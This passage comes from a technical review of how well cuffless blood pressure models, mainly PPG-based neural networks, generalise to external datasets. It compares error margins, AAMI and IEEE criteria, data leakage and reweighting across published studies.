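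This network nevertheless fails a 5 mmHg margin for the rise in MAE on three of the four datasets. Its error rose by 7.2 mmHg on Sensors, 10.8 on UCI and 11.1 on PPGBP. Such large rises were possible because the network did much worse than predicting the local average would have. On BCG its error rose by only 1.0 mmHg, which is within the margin, although its MAE of 14.99 is worse than the estimated 12.2 for predicting the average.

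Moulaeifard and colleagues used bootstrap tests to compare models on the same test data, not to test the change from one dataset to another. Even if all the recordings from one person count as a single result, the rises on Sensors, UCI and PPGBP are far too large to be due to chance. For BCG, which has 40 people, the estimated 95% interval for the rise runs from −2.7 to 4.7 mmHg. The rise is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, and the network passes the test against a 5 mmHg margin because the whole interval is below 5.

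BCG also shows why an error can fall without the model improving. The systolic MAE of the network trained on surgical patients fell from 12.70 to 10.05 mmHg. But blood pressure varies less in this mostly healthy group, with an SD of 15.3 mmHg compared with 18.9 in the surgical data. González and colleagues recommend a scaled error, which divides the model's MAE by that of a simple baseline. With the average blood pressure as the baseline, the scaled error fell from about 0.85 to 0.82, so most of the apparent improvement came from patients whose blood pressure was easier to predict.

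None of the calibration-free systolic results could meet the AAMI criterion. An MAE cannot exceed the RMSE for the same errors, so an MAE above 9.4 mmHg also rules it out. The lowest external systolic MAE was 9.75 mmHg, on BCG, from a network trained with the reweighting described below. Moulaeifard and colleagues instead use the IEEE grades and consider grade D unsuitable for clinical use. Every systolic result is grade D, including those from the calibrated split. Some diastolic results are better, such as 5.98 mmHg in the calibrated split, which is grade B. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) reports that PPG-based models have not consistently met the AAMI and ISO limits.

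### Weak signals and poor transfer

The networks that González and colleagues trained on each dataset help explain why the external networks failed. On Sensors, the networks trained on the dataset had errors of 17.46 and 17.29 mmHg, about the same as predicting the average. The signals in that dataset may contain little usable information about blood pressure, at least for networks of this kind, so a model trained elsewhere would have had little chance of doing well. On PPGBP, a network trained on the dataset reached an error of 11.01 mmHg, compared with 18.69 and 25.03 for the two external networks, so the signals did contain useful information that the external networks failed to extract.

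Moulaeifard and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger on datasets whose blood pressure distribution differed more from the training data. They compared only six datasets, and the difference in distribution can't explain the worst results. A network trained only on MIMIC-III had a systolic MAE of 15.47 mmHg on new MIMIC-III patients and 35.66 mmHg on Sensors, which comes from the same database. Predicting the MIMIC-III average for everyone in Sensors would give an estimated MAE of 19.6 mmHg. Both datasets cover the same hospital and the same kind of patients, so a more likely cause is a difference in how researchers selected and processed the signals.

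They also tried giving more weight to training recordings with blood pressures that were common in the target dataset. This improved 40 of 72 external results and lowered the systolic MAE by 2.66 mmHg on average, but the networks trained on MIMIC-III, which had the most room to improve, gained the most. As in the eICU study, reweighting did not help reliably. For the network trained on both groups, the error on Sensors rose by another 9.71 mmHg.

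### Verdicts by method

In both studies, the first results looked much better because of leakage or because the model was tested on patients from its training data. Models without that help had little accuracy to begin with, so it could not fall much further. The results differ mainly on the 5 mmHg margin. The revised intensive care model passed because its predictions were only slightly worse than predicting the local average, while the optical network failed on three datasets because its predictions were often much worse.

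The table applies each method to the external results. The last column covers systolic predictions from the calibration-free network trained on both groups, and applies the margins to MAE instead of RMSE. Apart from the p-value and the R-squared values, the verdicts are based on calculations not in the papers.

| Method | Azam and Singh, July 2025 | Azam and Singh, revised, systolic | Moulaeifard and colleagues, systolic |
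|---|---|---|---|
| Test against no change | Worse, p below 0.001 | Worse | Worse on three datasets, unclear on BCG |
| Margin of 5 mmHg | Passes | Passes | Fails on three datasets, passes on BCG |
| Margin of half the original advantage over the average | Systolic passes, diastolic fails | Fails | Fails on three datasets, inconclusive on BCG |
| AAMI criterion | Systolic probably passes, diastolic almost certainly fails | Fails | Fails on all four |
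| Comparison with the local average | Better (R-squared 0.845 and 0.319) | Slightly worse (R-squared −0.024) | Worse on three datasets, UCI unclear |
| Leakage check | Fails: blood pressure category among the inputs | Obvious leaks removed, but inputs cover the whole stay | No shared patients within PulseDB, but Sensors and UCI may overlap with the training data |
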